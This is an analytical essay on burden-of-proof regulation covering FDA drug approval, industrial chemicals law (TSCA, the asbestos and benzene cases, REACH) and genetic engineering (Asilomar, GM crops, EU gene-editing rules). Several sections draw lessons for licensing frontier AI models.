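### From laboratory to pharmacy

A company starts with laboratory and animal studies and then asks the FDA for permission to test the drug on people. Phase 1 usually involves 20 to 100 people and is meant to find a tolerable dose. In phase 2, up to several hundred patients take the drug, which gives a first indication of whether it helps. In phase 3, the company typically enrols 300 to 3,000 patients and randomly assigns them to receive either the new drug or a comparison, which is a placebo or the existing treatment. The company and the FDA agree beforehand on an endpoint, the outcome that will count as success, such as survival after five years. By convention,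 a drug that does nothing should have at most a 2.5% chance of passing.

Trials of this size miss rare harms. If a side effect occurs in one patient in 10,000, a trial that gives the drug to 3,000 people has only a 26% chance of including even one case.

The company pays for all of this. The drug maker Parke-Davis's submissions grew from 27 pages for a new product in 1938 to 12,370 for a contraceptive in 1962 and about 72,000 for the anaesthetic ketamine in 1968, according to Seidman. Since 1992 companies have also paid fees that fund the FDA's reviews. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, warns in *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) that these fees give drug companies leverage over their regulator.

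The FDA then decides whether a drug's benefits outweigh its risks for the use the company has named. Once the drug is on the market, doctors may also prescribe it for other uses.

After approval, companies must report adverse events, and the FDA searches health records for signs of harm. The FDA can withdraw a drug, but AI Now finds that the agency's power drops sharply once a product is on sale. In 2011 the FDA approved Makena, a drug meant to prevent premature births, on condition that a further trial confirm the benefit. The trial failed to do so in 2019, but the FDA did not withdraw its approval until 2023.

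Makena had received accelerated approval, one of several faster routes for drugs that treat serious conditions. This route lets a company rely on a surrogate endpoint, a quicker measure that should predict the real benefit, such as tumour shrinkage in place of longer survival. In a declared public health emergency, the FDA can also authorise an unapproved product that "may be effective" if its known and potential benefits outweigh its known and potential risks. It authorised the first Covid-19 vaccines this way in December 2020. *Peltzman Revisited* estimates that the speed of that decision brought unprecedented net benefits. The vaccines had gone through randomised trials with tens of thousands of volunteers, so the estimate is better evidence for speeding up the process than for accepting weaker proof.

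### What the 1962 law cost

The best-known attack on the 1962 law is the economist Sam Peltzman's *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973). Peltzman found that companies introduced an average of 41.5 new chemical entities a year from 1951 to 1962 but only 16.1 a year from 1963 to 1970. To isolate the law's effect, he fitted a statistical model to the years before it, predicting the number of new drugs from the number of prescriptions, spending on doctors and the stock of existing drugs. The model predicted 41 a year after 1962, and Peltzman attributed the whole shortfall to the law.

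By Peltzman's estimate, as Seidman summarizes it, consumers saved about $100 million a year by not buying useless drugs, lost $300–400 million because they got fewer drugs and less information, and lost another $50 million because new drugs put less pressure on the prices of existing ones. The net loss was equivalent to a 5–10% tax on medicines.

The estimate of the savings is the weakest part of Peltzman's analysis. Peltzman reasoned that if useless drugs had been fooling doctors, demand for them would have dropped as the doctors found out. Demand had hardly changed four years after launch, so Peltzman concluded that there was little waste to prevent. But Seidman observes that doctors learn little from experience unless they run large controlled experiments. The FDA later found that a third of the older drugs did not work, which suggests that doctors had kept prescribing them. In that case,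 the law saved patients more than Peltzman thought.

The estimate of lost drugs is also open to question, because Peltzman's model is based on 15 yearly observations and projects eight years beyond them. The model does account for the earlier fall in the number of new drugs, from 63 in 1959 to 27 just before the law passed.

The comparison with Britain is harder to dismiss. The United States introduced 1.13 times as many new drugs as Britain in 1960–61, but only about half as many in 1966–71. *Rx More Regulation or Better Therapies* reports that the FDA approved no new drugs for high blood pressure from 1963 to 1973, while they continued to appear in Britain. The FDA approved only two drugs for irregular heartbeat between 1962 and 1975. Some Americans probably died of strokes that a British doctor could have prevented. Nobody can identify these people, but everyone could see the thalidomide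 babies, so officials have a stronger motive to avoid missing a harm than to avoid imposing a needless restriction.

Still, some patients who waited for a heart drug were no worse off. In the 1980s the FDA approved two drugs, encainide and flecainide, that suppressed irregular heartbeats. Doctors gave them to people who had survived heart attacks, assuming that a steadier heartbeat would help them live longer. In a large randomised trial reported in 1989, such patients died more than twice as often on the drugs as on a placebo.

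Peltzman's analysis also omits the knowledge that the law produced. The legal scholar Amy Kapczynski, an adviser to AI Now, argues that people knew little about how drugs worked until an agency gave companies a reason to find out. But trials also became so expensive that companies neglected drugs for rare diseases, a problem that *Orphans in the Market* traces to the 1962 reforms.

### How strong should the proof be?

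The 2.5% convention applies equally to drugs for mild and deadly diseases. Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019), in *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?*, propose choosing the error rate that minimises expected harm to patients instead. They assume that a new drug is equally likely to work or to be useless with side effects. In simple form, they minimise:

Expected cost = ½ × c₁ × (αN + n) + ½ × c₂ × N × (β + γn)

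The first half is the loss if the drug is useless. c₁ is the harm it does to each patient, α is the chance that it passes the trial, N is the number of people with the disease, and n is the number of trial participants who take the drug. The second half is the loss if the drug works. Each patient who goes without it loses c₂, and β is the chance that the trial wrongly rejects it. The term γn represents delay, because a larger trial keeps a good drug from everyone for longer. A stricter test lowers α, the rate of missed harms, but raises β, the rate of needless restrictions, and only a larger trial can lower both.

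An earlier version, *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?* (Montazerhodjat and Lo, 2015), sets c₁ at 0.07 for every drug and takes c₂ from American data on death and disability, on a scale from 0 (no loss of health) to 1 (death). Of the 25 leading causes of death it covers, pancreatic cancer is the most severe and chronic kidney disease the least.

| Disease | Severity (c₂) | Best chance of passing a useless drug (α) |
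|---|---|---|
| Pancreatic cancer | 0.71 | 27.9% |
| Cirrhosis of the liver | 0.49 | 16.6% |
| Ischaemic heart disease | 0.12 | 3.3% |
| Prostate cancer | 0.05 | 1.2% |
| Chronic kidney disease | 0.04 | 1.1% |
| Convention for all diseases | – | 2.5% |

A patient with pancreatic cancer loses ten times as much from missing a working drug as from taking a useless one, so the formula allows many more useless drugs through. For kidney disease, missing a working drug does less harm than taking a useless one, so the conventional test is too lax. The 2019 version puts the acceptable chance that a useless drug passes at 23.9–27.8% for pancreatic cancer and 1.2–1.5% for prostate cancer.

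These figures depend heavily on the assumption that half of all candidates work. If only one in ten did, the best rate for pancreatic cancer would fall from 28% to less than 9%, using the same formula and trial size. That is still well above 2.5%, so the main conclusion holds. But a looser standard could lower the proportion of candidates that work, because companies would have more reason to submit useless drugs if more than a quarter of them passed.

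The FDA has not adopted a sliding scale of this kind, but it has become more open to Bayesian statistics, which combine trial results with earlier information. *Regulatory Expectations for Bayesian Methods in Drug and Biologic Clinical Trials* (2026) describes the agency's draft guidance, under which companies that want this flexibility must do more to test the trial's design in advance.

### An FDA for AI

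In *An FDA for Algorithms* (2016), the lawyer Andrew Tutt proposed an agency that could keep the riskiest algorithms, such as those that drive cars, off the market until trials had shown they were safe and effective. In 2023 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, asked the US Senate for an agency that would license the most capable models. These models would have to pass specific tests before deployment, such as a test of whether they can copy themselves. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safe before sale* (2023) drew on the FDA's rules for medical devices to recommend closer oversight of the most capable models. Adam Thierer and Neil Chilson called such licensing a recipe for stagnation.

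A drug trial tests the particular use for which a company seeks approval, but a single frontier model may write software, give medical advice and plan a burglary. AI Now concludes that the FDA's approach works best for finished applications and that regulators may never be able to list a general-purpose model's possible harms in advance. The FDA's record supports the first point. By May 2024 it had cleared more than 800 medical devices that use AI, according to *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for approving frontier models that draws on Daniel Carpenter and Carson Ezell's 2024 paper about an FDA for AI. Generative AI is causing difficulty even with medical devices, and in August 2026 the FDA asked for advice on how to regulate those that contain it, as Reuter (2026) reported in *FDA seeks feedback on generative AI regulations*.

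Doctors often prescribe approved drugs for unapproved uses, which makes the contrast between drugs and AI models less sharp. However, a doctor decides whether to prescribe the drug, and the patient bears most of the harm. People can use an AI model without a prescriber's approval, and some want to harm others.

Regulators could avoid the question of intended use by requiring proof that a model lacks certain dangerous abilities, as Altman suggested. This would resemble the 1938 law, which covered safety but not efficacy. AI Now objects that without evidence of benefits, nobody can judge which risks are worth taking. Oncologists, for example, accept side effects from a cancer drug that would rule out a hay fever pill. Frontier models have no agreed endpoint, and officials would have to weigh faster medical research against more cyberattacks without a common measure.

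Controlled trials are possible for some of these dangers. Researchers can give a model to a randomly chosen half of a group of volunteers and see whether they get further with a hazardous task than the other half. Such a trial measures how much the model helps a typical person, but one very unusual person may be enough to cause a catastrophe. Suppose one user in ten million would use the model to cause a disaster. A trial with 3,000 volunteers would have a 0.03% chance of including such a person, while a service with 100 million users would have about ten of them.

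This also limits how far Isakov and colleagues' method can help. Their formula adds up harm patient by patient, and a trial's design fixes its error rates, whereas no one knows how often current safety tests would pass a dangerous model. Their reasoning still supports a stricter standard. In the release example from the previous section, a missed harm is about 500 times as bad as a needless delay, so the tolerable error rate would be far below 2.5%.

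Frequent updates are a more manageable problem. A drug stays the same for decades, but developers may replace an AI model within months, and the FDA usually aims to review a new drug in about ten months. For medical devices that use AI, the agency can approve planned changes in advance, so the manufacturer can make them without applying again. A regulator could treat small adjustments to frontier models the same way. But a new round of training that might add unexpected abilities would need a new review, because nobody could describe the result beforehand.

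Thalidomide injured American babies while it was still an experimental drug, so a rule that covered only sales would not have protected them. An agency that reviewed only public releases would likewise miss AI models that a developer uses internally or shares with a few partners. *Certified Safe* therefore proposes two approvals, one before large-scale training and one before deployment. It also lists preparations that governments should make before applying any such scheme to frontier models.

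AI regulators can adopt the burden of proof from drug approval more easily than the drug trial. They can require a developer to document its training data, test the model and show the results before release, even if the tests are imperfect. AI Now adds that large technology companies treat fines as a cost of doing business, while no drug company can ignore an agency that controls its access to the market. The case for requiring approval before release is strongest for open-weight models, because a developer cannot recall weights that others have downloaded. A developer that runs a model on its own servers can shut it down within hours, much faster than the FDA could remove Makena from the market.

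The Trump administration has ruled out an approval agency for AI. "There will not be an FDA for AI," the White House's outgoing AI adviser, Sriram Krishnan, told the *Financial Times* in July 2026, as quoted in PYMNTS's *White House Adviser Says Trump Won't Create 'FDA for AI'* (2026). Krishnan said that an agency requiring "a team of lawyers before you can get a model out" would slow progress. Some lawmakers have nonetheless proposed bills that would require approval. Weeks before Krishnan's remarks, the administration had made Anthropic pull the latest version of its Mythos model and had paused the launch of an OpenAI model. The government can therefore still block American developers' models, but no licensing law sets out what evidence developers would need to win approval.

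## Industrial chemicals: who has to produce the evidence

An American drug company must produce evidence before it can sell a drug. For decades, by contrast, companies could go on selling industrial chemicals such as solvents and flame retardants that nobody had tested. In 2006 the European Union put the burden of proof on the makers. The law changed what companies had to submit, but its practical effect was smaller than its slogan, "no data, no market", suggests.

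### The Toxic Substances Control Act

Congress passed the Toxic Substances Control Act in 1976 to cover chemicals that fell outside the laws on food, drugs and pesticides. About 62,000 substances were already on the market when the EPA drew up its first inventory, and the Act let companies keep making them without submitting any tests. The EPA could order tests, but first it generally had to find either that a substance might present an "unreasonable risk" or that companies made it in large quantities and many people came into contact with it. The EPA therefore often needed evidence of risk before it could require a company to test a substance.

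By 2005 it had required tests on fewer than 200 of the 62,000 substances, according to the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. The legal scholar Rothschild (2024) writes that nobody has tested the vast majority of these chemicals for safety.

New chemicals faced a slightly stricter rule. A company had to notify the EPA 90 days before it started production, and could go ahead if the agency did not object in time, much as drug companies could under the 1938 law. The company did not have to run any tests for the notice, and most notices contained no health data. The Act required companies to report any evidence of substantial risk they came across, but this gave them a reason not to run tests that might find some.

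### Lead in petrol and benzene at work

Two court cases from the same period arose under other laws. They concern the standard of proof when the burden is on the regulator.

Oil companies had added lead to petrol since the 1920s to stop engines from knocking. The Clean Air Act let the EPA restrict fuel additives whose emissions "will endanger the public health or welfare". In 1973 the EPA ordered refiners to cut the lead in stages, to an average of 0.5 grams a gallon by 1979, according to the Environmental Law Reporter (1975). Ethyl Corporation, which sold the additive, and other manufacturers sued. They wanted the EPA to prove that lead from cars had harmed someone, which was hard to do because people also took in lead from food, water and old paint.

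A three-judge panel struck the rules down in January 1975, but the full appeals court reinstated them the following year by five votes to four. The majority in *Ethyl Corp. v. Environmental Protection Agency* said that regulators must deal with conflicting evidence and sometimes with "little or no evidence at all". They read "endanger" to cover threatened harm as well as actual harm, and held that the worse the harm, the less likely it needs to be before the EPA can act. The EPA could also base its judgement on several studies taken together, even if each was inconclusive. Environmental Law Reporter's *Precautionary Controls* (1976) noted how deeply the judges disagreed.

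Better evidence came once the rules were in force. A national health survey found that the average amount of lead in Americans' blood fell by about 37% between 1976 and 1980, tracking the decline in the amount of lead in petrol. Nobody could have observed this while refiners were still adding as much lead as before.

The benzene case had the opposite outcome. Benzene is an ingredient of petrol and many solvents, and at high concentrations it causes leukaemia. In 1978 the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which regulates American workplaces, cut the limit in the air from 10 parts per million (ppm) to 1 ppm. It had little direct evidence of harm at 10 ppm. One study by Dow Chemical had found three leukaemia deaths among 594 workers, where 0.2 would be normal, but all three had probably worked with other suspect chemicals too. OSHA relied instead on its general policy for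 substances that cause cancer. It assumed that no level was safe unless industry proved otherwise, and set the limit as low as companies could achieve without being ruined. OSHA estimated that the new limit would require companies to spend $266 million on equipment and would reduce the exposure of 35,000 workers.

Companies challenged the limit and won in the U.S. Supreme Court in 1980, in *Industrial Union Dept., AFL-CIO v. American Petroleum Institute*. Justice John Paul Stevens, writing for a plurality, held that "safe" does not mean free of risk, and that OSHA could not shift the burden of proof to industry when Congress had not done so. OSHA had to show that it was "at least more likely than not" that years of exposure to 10 ppm posed a significant risk.

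Stevens gave two examples to explain "significant". A one-in-a-billion chance of fatal cancer from a drink of chlorinated water is clearly not significant, but a reasonable person might well want to reduce a one-in-a-thousand chance of death from regularly breathing petrol vapour that is 2% benzene. These risks differ by a factor of a million, and the plurality let OSHA choose a threshold between them.

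OSHA could perhaps have met this test with its opponents' figures. An industry witness had testified that, on cautious assumptions, exposure at the old limit would cause at most two deaths every six years among about 30,000 workers. Over a 45-year working life, that is one death per 2,000 workers, half the rate in Stevens's second example. But OSHA had rejected the estimate because it thought the data were too poor for any such calculation.

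The two rulings conflict less than their reputations suggest. Both left the burden on the regulator without demanding scientific certainty. The EPA had found a "significant risk of harm" from lead, whereas OSHA had declined to make any such finding for benzene. Making that finding took time. In 1986, when the D.C. Circuit called it "undisputed" in *In re United Steelworkers of America, AFL-CIO-CLC* that benzene poses significant health risks, the limit was still 10 ppm. OSHA adopted the 1 ppm limit in 1987, nine years after its first attempt, this time with a numerical estimate of the risk.

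### The asbestos ban

Asbestos was the main test of the Toxic Substances Control Act, and the evidence against it was far stronger than the evidence against benzene at 10 ppm. The EPA began work in 1979 and reviewed more than a hundred studies. In 1989 it issued a three-stage ban on most asbestos products. It expected the ban to save 148 or 202 lives, depending on whether it discounted future lives, at a cost of $450–800 million.

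Manufacturers sued, and the Fifth Circuit overturned most of the ban in *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA* (1991). The judges accepted that asbestos kills. But the Act required the EPA to use the "least burdensome" measure that would give adequate protection, and they read this as requiring the agency to start with the mildest option, such as a warning label, and work out the costs and benefits of each step before reaching a ban. The EPA had compared only having no further rules with having no asbestos.

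The judges also examined the products one by one. The EPA's figures imply that the ban as a whole would cost roughly $2–5 million per life saved. The cost per life was $43–76 million for asbestos pipe and $72–106 million for shingles. Brakes accounted for nearly three-quarters of the deaths that the ban would prevent, and the Fifth Circuit found the EPA's case on brakes impressive. However, a study the EPA had commissioned warned that asbestos-free replacements might not work safely in older cars, and the EPA had not estimated how many people might die in crashes as a result.

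That was a fair objection, since a ban should not kill more drivers than the number of mechanics it saves. The judges' treatment of missing data is harder to defend. Asbestos cancers take decades to appear, but the EPA had counted only the lives saved by 2000 and listed lives saved later as "unquantified benefits". The judges correctly called the 13-year period far too short, but they then measured the costs against the few lives that the EPA had counted, so the incomplete estimate of harm favoured the product.

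After ten years of work failed to remove one of the best-documented carcinogens, the Act seemed to be a dead letter, as Rothschild puts it, and the EPA stopped trying to ban chemicals under it. Congress rewrote the Act in 2016, deleting the "least burdensome" requirement and telling the EPA to ignore cost when judging whether a risk is unreasonable. The agency considers cost only when it chooses a remedy. It can now order tests without first finding a risk, and it must decide on each new chemical before production starts. For chemicals already on the market, the EPA still has to make the case for restrictions.

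In March 2024 the EPA used the new powers to ban chrysotile, the only type of asbestos that companies still imported, though some chlorine plants have up to 12 years to replace it. In June 2025 the agency told the Fifth Circuit, where industry was challenging the ban, that it would reconsider the rule, but it dropped that plan within weeks and resumed its defence. By the time of the ban, American asbestos consumption had already fallen from about 800,000 tonnes in 1973 to a few hundred tonnes a year, largely because of stricter workplace rules and lawsuits by sick workers. Even under a permissive chemicals law, makers may have to pay damages, but these come after people have fallen ill and cannot reverse the harm.

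### REACH: "no data, no market"

The European Commission had written in 2000 that reversing the burden of proof could not become a general rule. REACH, the EU's 2006 regulation on the registration, evaluation, authorisation and restriction of chemicals, came close to making it one for this industry. In the words of the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013), REACH gives industry "greater responsibility" for managing the risks and providing safety information. It works in four steps:

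1. Registration. Any company that makes or imports at least one tonne of a substance a year must send a dossier to the European Chemicals Agency (ECHA) in Helsinki. The required tests increase at 10, 100 and 1,000 tonnes. Without a registration, the company may not sell the substance.
2. Evaluation. ECHA checks a share of the dossiers, and national authorities examine substances that worry them. Either can lead to a demand for more tests.
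3. Authorisation. ECHA keeps a list of about 250 substances of very high concern, such as those that cause cancer or build up in the body. The Commission has moved around 60 of them to a second list, and nobody may use those after a set date without permission. An applicant must show that it controls the risk adequately or, failing that, that the benefits outweigh the risk and no suitable alternative exists.
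4. Restriction. The EU can limit or ban any substance that poses an unacceptable risk. Here the authorities have to make the case.

REACH therefore puts the full burden on companies only for basic data and for a short list of the most hazardous substances. For the thousands of other substances, a company must supply the evidence but doesn't have to persuade anyone that the substance is safe before selling it.

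Companies have registered more than 22,000 substances, and many of the dossiers are poor. German federal institutes reported in 2018 that roughly a third of the dossiers they had examined for high-volume substances did not meet the data requirements. ECHA found gaps in well over half of the dossiers it checked that year, although it tends to pick ones that look doubtful. Companies can usually keep selling a substance while they dispute the gaps or run the missing tests. In practice the rule has been closer to "no dossier, no market", and a regulator with too few staff to read the dossiers gets only part of the evidence the law requires.

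When the Commission proposed REACH in 2003, it expected direct costs to the chemical industry of €2.3 billion over 11 years and suggested that the health benefits might reach €50 billion over 30 years. A 2018 review found that companies had already spent about the expected amount on the first two registration deadlines. The benefits are much less certain, because nobody knows how many illnesses the new data have prevented.

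The Commission promised in 2020 to revise REACH and has repeatedly postponed its proposal. In September 2025 its internal scrutiny board rejected the assessment of the revision's likely effects, and the Commission missed its end-of-year target for proposing a text. Work continued into 2026, while industry asked for simpler rules and environmental groups asked for faster bans.

### How often are the alarms false?

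Opponents of laws like REACH predict many needless restrictions. In *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, written for the European Environment Agency in 2013, Hansen and Tickner tried to count such mistakes. They collected 88 alleged cases of over-regulation by searching the literature and interviewing experts from industry, universities and campaign groups. They counted a case as genuine only if a government had acted against a suspected risk and scientists later had "high confidence", meaning at least 67%, that the risk did not exist. To judge this, they consulted international scientific reviews first, then national ones, then journal articles.

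| Verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The risk was real | 28 | Acid rain |
| The science is unsettled | 32 | Mobile phones and cancer |
| Nobody regulated it | 11 | The MMR vaccine and autism |
| The critics ignored other harms | 7 | Nuclear power |
| The remedy carried risks of its own | 6 | Nitrites in bacon |
| A genuine false alarm | 4 | Saccharin |

The other three genuine cases were food irradiation, the 1976 mass vaccination of Americans against swine flu, and a decision to plant extra maize in 1971 for fear of a crop disease. Only saccharin and irradiation involved restrictions on a product. The swine flu precaution was itself a large intervention. About 40 million people received the vaccine before officials stopped the programme over reports of a rare nerve disease, and the epidemic never came.

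Hansen and Tickner conclude that the fear of false alarms is misplaced. Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, had already criticised an earlier version of their study for calling risks "real" when nobody had demonstrated any harm. Cox argues that in some cases it treated a regulator's deliberately pessimistic assumption as a measurement. The Scientific Alliance, a lobby group, objects in Cambridge Network's *Perils of precaution* that the confidence test is subjective and that genetically modified crops do not belong among the unsettled cases. It also wrongly claims that the study treats the MMR scare as unsettled.

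The test has its own burden of proof, because it counts a restriction as needless only if scientists can show that the danger was absent, and they seldom can. The International Agency for Research on Cancer had put just one substance in its category "probably not carcinogenic to humans". If all 32 unsettled cases turned out to be harmless, and governments had acted in every one, the number of false alarms would rise from four to 36. The sample also can't be used to estimate an error rate, because it consists of cases that critics chose to complain about and leaves out products that companies gave up on before anyone heard of them. The study does show that critics' favourite examples were often bad ones, since at least 11 involved no regulation and many of the dangers were real.

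### Products already in use

The 1991 asbestos ruling left part of the ban in place. According to the EPA's *Asbestos Ban and Phase Out*, flooring felt, rollboard and some kinds of paper remained illegal, and so did any new use of asbestos. A company could therefore sell asbestos brake pads but could not put the same fibre into a product that had never contained it, regardless of which was more dangerous.

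Lawmakers have practical reasons to treat existing products more gently. People depend on them, factories would have to close without them, and the owners can say exactly what they would lose. But the exemption also protects old products from safer competitors. If only new products require data, a manufacturer may keep using an untested solvent to avoid the paperwork and delay of replacing it. The Toxic Substances Control Act created this incentive by requiring a notice for each new chemical and nothing for the 62,000 old ones.

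REACH offers a better model. It let companies keep selling existing substances if they registered them by deadlines in 2010, 2013 or 2018, with the largest volumes and some of the most hazardous substances due first. The FDA did something similar when it reviewed the drugs it had approved before 1962. In both cases the exemption was temporary, and a company that still had no evidence when it ended could lose the right to sell its product.

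Legislators writing a law on frontier models would face the same choice about models already in use. If the law permanently exempted them, developers would have a reason to release as much as possible before it took effect, and users might stay with older, less safe models. A deadline for submitting evidence would work for models that run on the developer's own servers, but it would have little effect on open-weight models released before the law.

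## Genetic engineering: the 1974 pause, modified crops and mirror bacteria

In genetic engineering, scientists raised the alarm themselves before there was anything to sell, whereas chemical regulators spent decades catching up with products already on sale. The scientists paused some experiments in 1974 and then agreed on safeguards that matched the estimated danger. The United States later regulated modified crops fairly permissively, while Europe was much stricter. Since 2024, biologists have asked for a near-ban on mirror bacteria, which nobody can make yet.

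### The pause and the Asilomar conference

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different species and have bacteria copy it. The joined DNA is called recombinant DNA. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned to put DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Colleagues objected, and Berg postponed the experiment.

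In July 1974 Berg, Baltimore and colleagues published *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, asking scientists everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment until someone had tried to evaluate the hazards. According to *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*, the first would give bacteria resistance genes that their species did not already have, and the second would link genes from animal viruses to plasmids, small rings of DNA that bacteria copy. The pause was voluntary, but scientists appear to have observed it.

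The pause lasted until February 1975, when about 140 people, nearly all of them scientists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California. They decided that most of the work should go ahead and set out four levels of containment. According to the *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules*, containment should match the estimated risk "as closely as possible".

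| Level | Experiments | Main precautions |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Joining DNA from bacteria that already swap genes in nature | Lab coats, no eating or drinking, prompt disinfection |
| Low | New combinations that seem unlikely to make the host more dangerous | Access for staff only, no pipetting by mouth, safety cabinets for work that makes aerosols |
| Moderate | Most work with animal viruses, or with unidentified fragments of DNA from mammals and birds | Gloves, air pressure below that outside, weakened host bacteria |
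| High | Organisms that could cause severe disease or ecological damage | Airlocks, showers on leaving, treated air and waste, rigorously tested weakened hosts |

Participants put the most trust in weakened hosts, bacteria that would die outside the laboratory. They still ruled out a few experiments, including those using toxin genes or DNA from highly dangerous microbes, and cultures of more than ten litres that could make something harmful. The default for everything else was to proceed with safeguards. Participants admitted that their first estimates of risk would be "difficult and intuitive", so they wanted safeguards to start strict and change as knowledge improved.

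In 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded much of American biology, issued guidelines modelled on the conference's and required grant recipients to follow them. In 1977, specialists in infectious disease concluded that the laboratory strain of *E. coli* could not be turned into an epidemic germ. NIH scientists then tested one of the original fears by exposing mice in a high-containment laboratory to bacteria carrying the DNA of a mouse tumour virus. The bacteria infected the mice far less readily than the virus did, or not at all. The NIH began relaxing its guidelines in 1978, and by the early 1980s most experiments needed only ordinary good laboratory practice.

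The strict early rules restricted some research needlessly. In 1978 a Harvard team that wanted to clone the human insulin gene took its work to Porton Down, a former biological-warfare laboratory in England, because the team lacked the containment that the NIH required. Genentech and its academic partners made human insulin first, using a chemically assembled gene, which came under milder rules. James Watson later regretted signing the 1974 letter.

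### Why the pause worked, and what it left out

It is hard to study a danger before allowing an activity if only the activity can reveal the danger. *Trust in Science* quotes Philippe Kourilsky, who took part in the conference, asking how anyone could find out the truth "without experimenting". Containment let scientists make the suspect organisms, test them and destroy them without exposing the public.

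The pause was also easier to maintain because few laboratories could do the work, and most depended on a handful of public funders who could cut off their grants. Researchers gave up little by obeying it, since it was short and covered only some experiments. Frontier AI meets only some of these conditions. A small number of companies can train the most capable models, but private investors fund most of the work, and competitors gain from one another's delays.

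The organisers deliberately left ethics and biological weapons off the agenda, and *Asilomar Conference* (2018) notes that the meeting's broader implications remain controversial. Critics object that the scientists who wanted to do the research also defined its risks. The city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, made a similar complaint in 1976. It halted the riskier experiments at Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology for several months while a panel of residents studied them. The panel recommended letting the work resume with some extra safeguards.

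The omission of weapons was more serious. Soviet biologists attended the conference while their government was setting up a secret weapons programme, whose scientists later engineered antibiotic-resistant plague. This resembled the first kind of experiment the 1974 letter had asked everyone to postpone. Containment levels prevent accidents but don't stop people who intend to release the organism.

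### Modified crops: two ways to decide what needs review

Modified crops have to leave the laboratory to be useful, and their pollen and seeds can spread. In 1986 the White House decided that existing laws and agencies could handle this. US regulators focus on the product, so a modified maize plant needs scrutiny if it has a risky trait, such as making its own insecticide, but not merely because it was genetically engineered. Since 1992 the FDA has treated food from modified plants like other food. Companies are legally responsible for the food's safety and usually consult the agency before selling it, but they are not required to.

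Regulators have not applied this principle consistently. The Department of Agriculture long reviewed mainly those modified plants made with DNA from a plant pest, often the bacterium that carried the new gene into the plant. Two crops with the same trait could therefore be treated differently because of how developers inserted the trait. In 2020 the department exempted many plants that conventional breeding could have produced, but a federal court struck down the new rule in December 2024.

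European law regulates organisms according to how they were made. Directive 2001/18 covers any organism whose genetic material has been altered in a way that does not occur naturally through mating or recombination. Releasing one requires consent, and the applicant must submit an environmental risk assessment and a monitoring plan. Consent to market a crop lasts at most ten years before it needs renewal. The approval regime resembles the one for medicines, except that elected governments vote on the products. The member states seldom reach the required majority for or against a crop, so the decision usually falls to the European Commission. European farmers grow only one modified crop, an insect-resistant maize authorised in 1998, though their animals eat large amounts of imported modified soya.

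### What the WTO panel decided

The EU stopped approving new modified crops in late 1998, although no law required it to. Several governments had said they would block approvals until there were stricter rules on labelling and traceability. The United States, Canada and Argentina complained to the World Trade Organization (WTO) in 2003, and a panel ruled on the dispute, *EC–Biotech*, in 2006.

The panel found that the EU had operated a general moratorium between 1999 and 2003, and that this had led to "undue delay" in its approval procedures. It also found undue delay in the individual applications for 24 of 27 products, and ruled against nine bans that six member states had imposed on crops the EU had already approved. WTO rules allow provisional measures when there is too little evidence to assess a risk, but the EU's scientific committees had already assessed these crops and found no reason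 for a ban. A government could therefore keep its ban only if a risk assessment supported it.

The complaint succeeded because the EU had left applications unanswered. An approval regime can therefore act as a ban without anyone having to justify one, because regulators must give reasons for refusing an application but not for delaying it. The panel declined to rule on whether modified crops were safe, whether they were "like" conventional ones, whether the EU was entitled to require approval before sale, or whether the precautionary principle had become part of general international law. It did not find that modified crops are safe or that precaution is illegal, although people often cite the case as if it had.

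### Gene editing and the new EU rules

Since the 1930s, breeders have used radiation, and later chemicals, to cause random mutations in seeds, keeping the few plants that turn out well. The 2001 directive exempted these methods because they had a long safety record. Gene editing, with tools such as CRISPR, changes DNA at a chosen place and usually alters much less of it. In July 2018 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the exemption did not cover mutation techniques that had appeared or mostly developed since 2001. Gene-edited plants therefore needed full authorisation even if they had only one deliberate change, although plants with thousands of random mutations from the older methods remained exempt.

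The judges reasoned that the risks of the new techniques might be similar to those of inserting foreign genes. They were applying the exemption as lawmakers had written it, but the result resembles the American exemption for old chemicals. The ruling was also hard to enforce, because no laboratory test can tell an edited plant from a conventional one if their DNA is identical.

Lawmakers replaced this arrangement in June 2026. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation on Plants Obtained by Certain New Genomic Techniques and Their Products* (2026) divides edited plants into two categories. A category 1 plant is one that could have arisen naturally or through conventional breeding. To qualify, it must meet these conditions:

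- Each targeted edit replaces or inserts at most 20 nucleotides, the "letters" of DNA. A deletion can be any length.
- No sequence that codes for a protein contains more than three such edits.
- Longer insertions come only from plants that breeders could cross with the crop, and they do not break up an existing gene in a new way.
- The total is at most 20 changes for each copy of the genome. Bread wheat has six copies and could therefore have 120.
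- The edits are not meant to make the plant tolerate herbicides or produce a known insecticide.

A developer who wants to sell such a plant must send its DNA data to the European Food Safety Authority, which has 30 working days to say whether the plant meets the conditions. If the data are missing, the request fails. The developer therefore still has the burden of proof, but must prove that the plant is equivalent to a conventional one rather than that it is safe. Once the plant qualifies, the rules for genetically modified organisms no longer apply, except that organic farmers may not use it. All other edited plants fall into category 2 and still need authorisation, with a risk assessment adapted to each case.

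EUbusiness' *EU final go ahead to new GMO techniques for plants* describes the reform as a shift from judging a plant by how it was made to judging it by its genetics. The shift is incomplete, because herbicide-tolerant crops lose category 1 status only if they are edited, even though, according to the regulation's preamble, such crops can encourage resistant weeds "regardless of the breeding technique". The conditions for category 1 also measure how much DNA has changed, which is a poor guide to danger because a plant equivalent to conventional ones can still be unsafe to eat. In 1970 American growers had to give up the Lenape potato, a conventionally bred variety, because it contained too much of a natural toxin.

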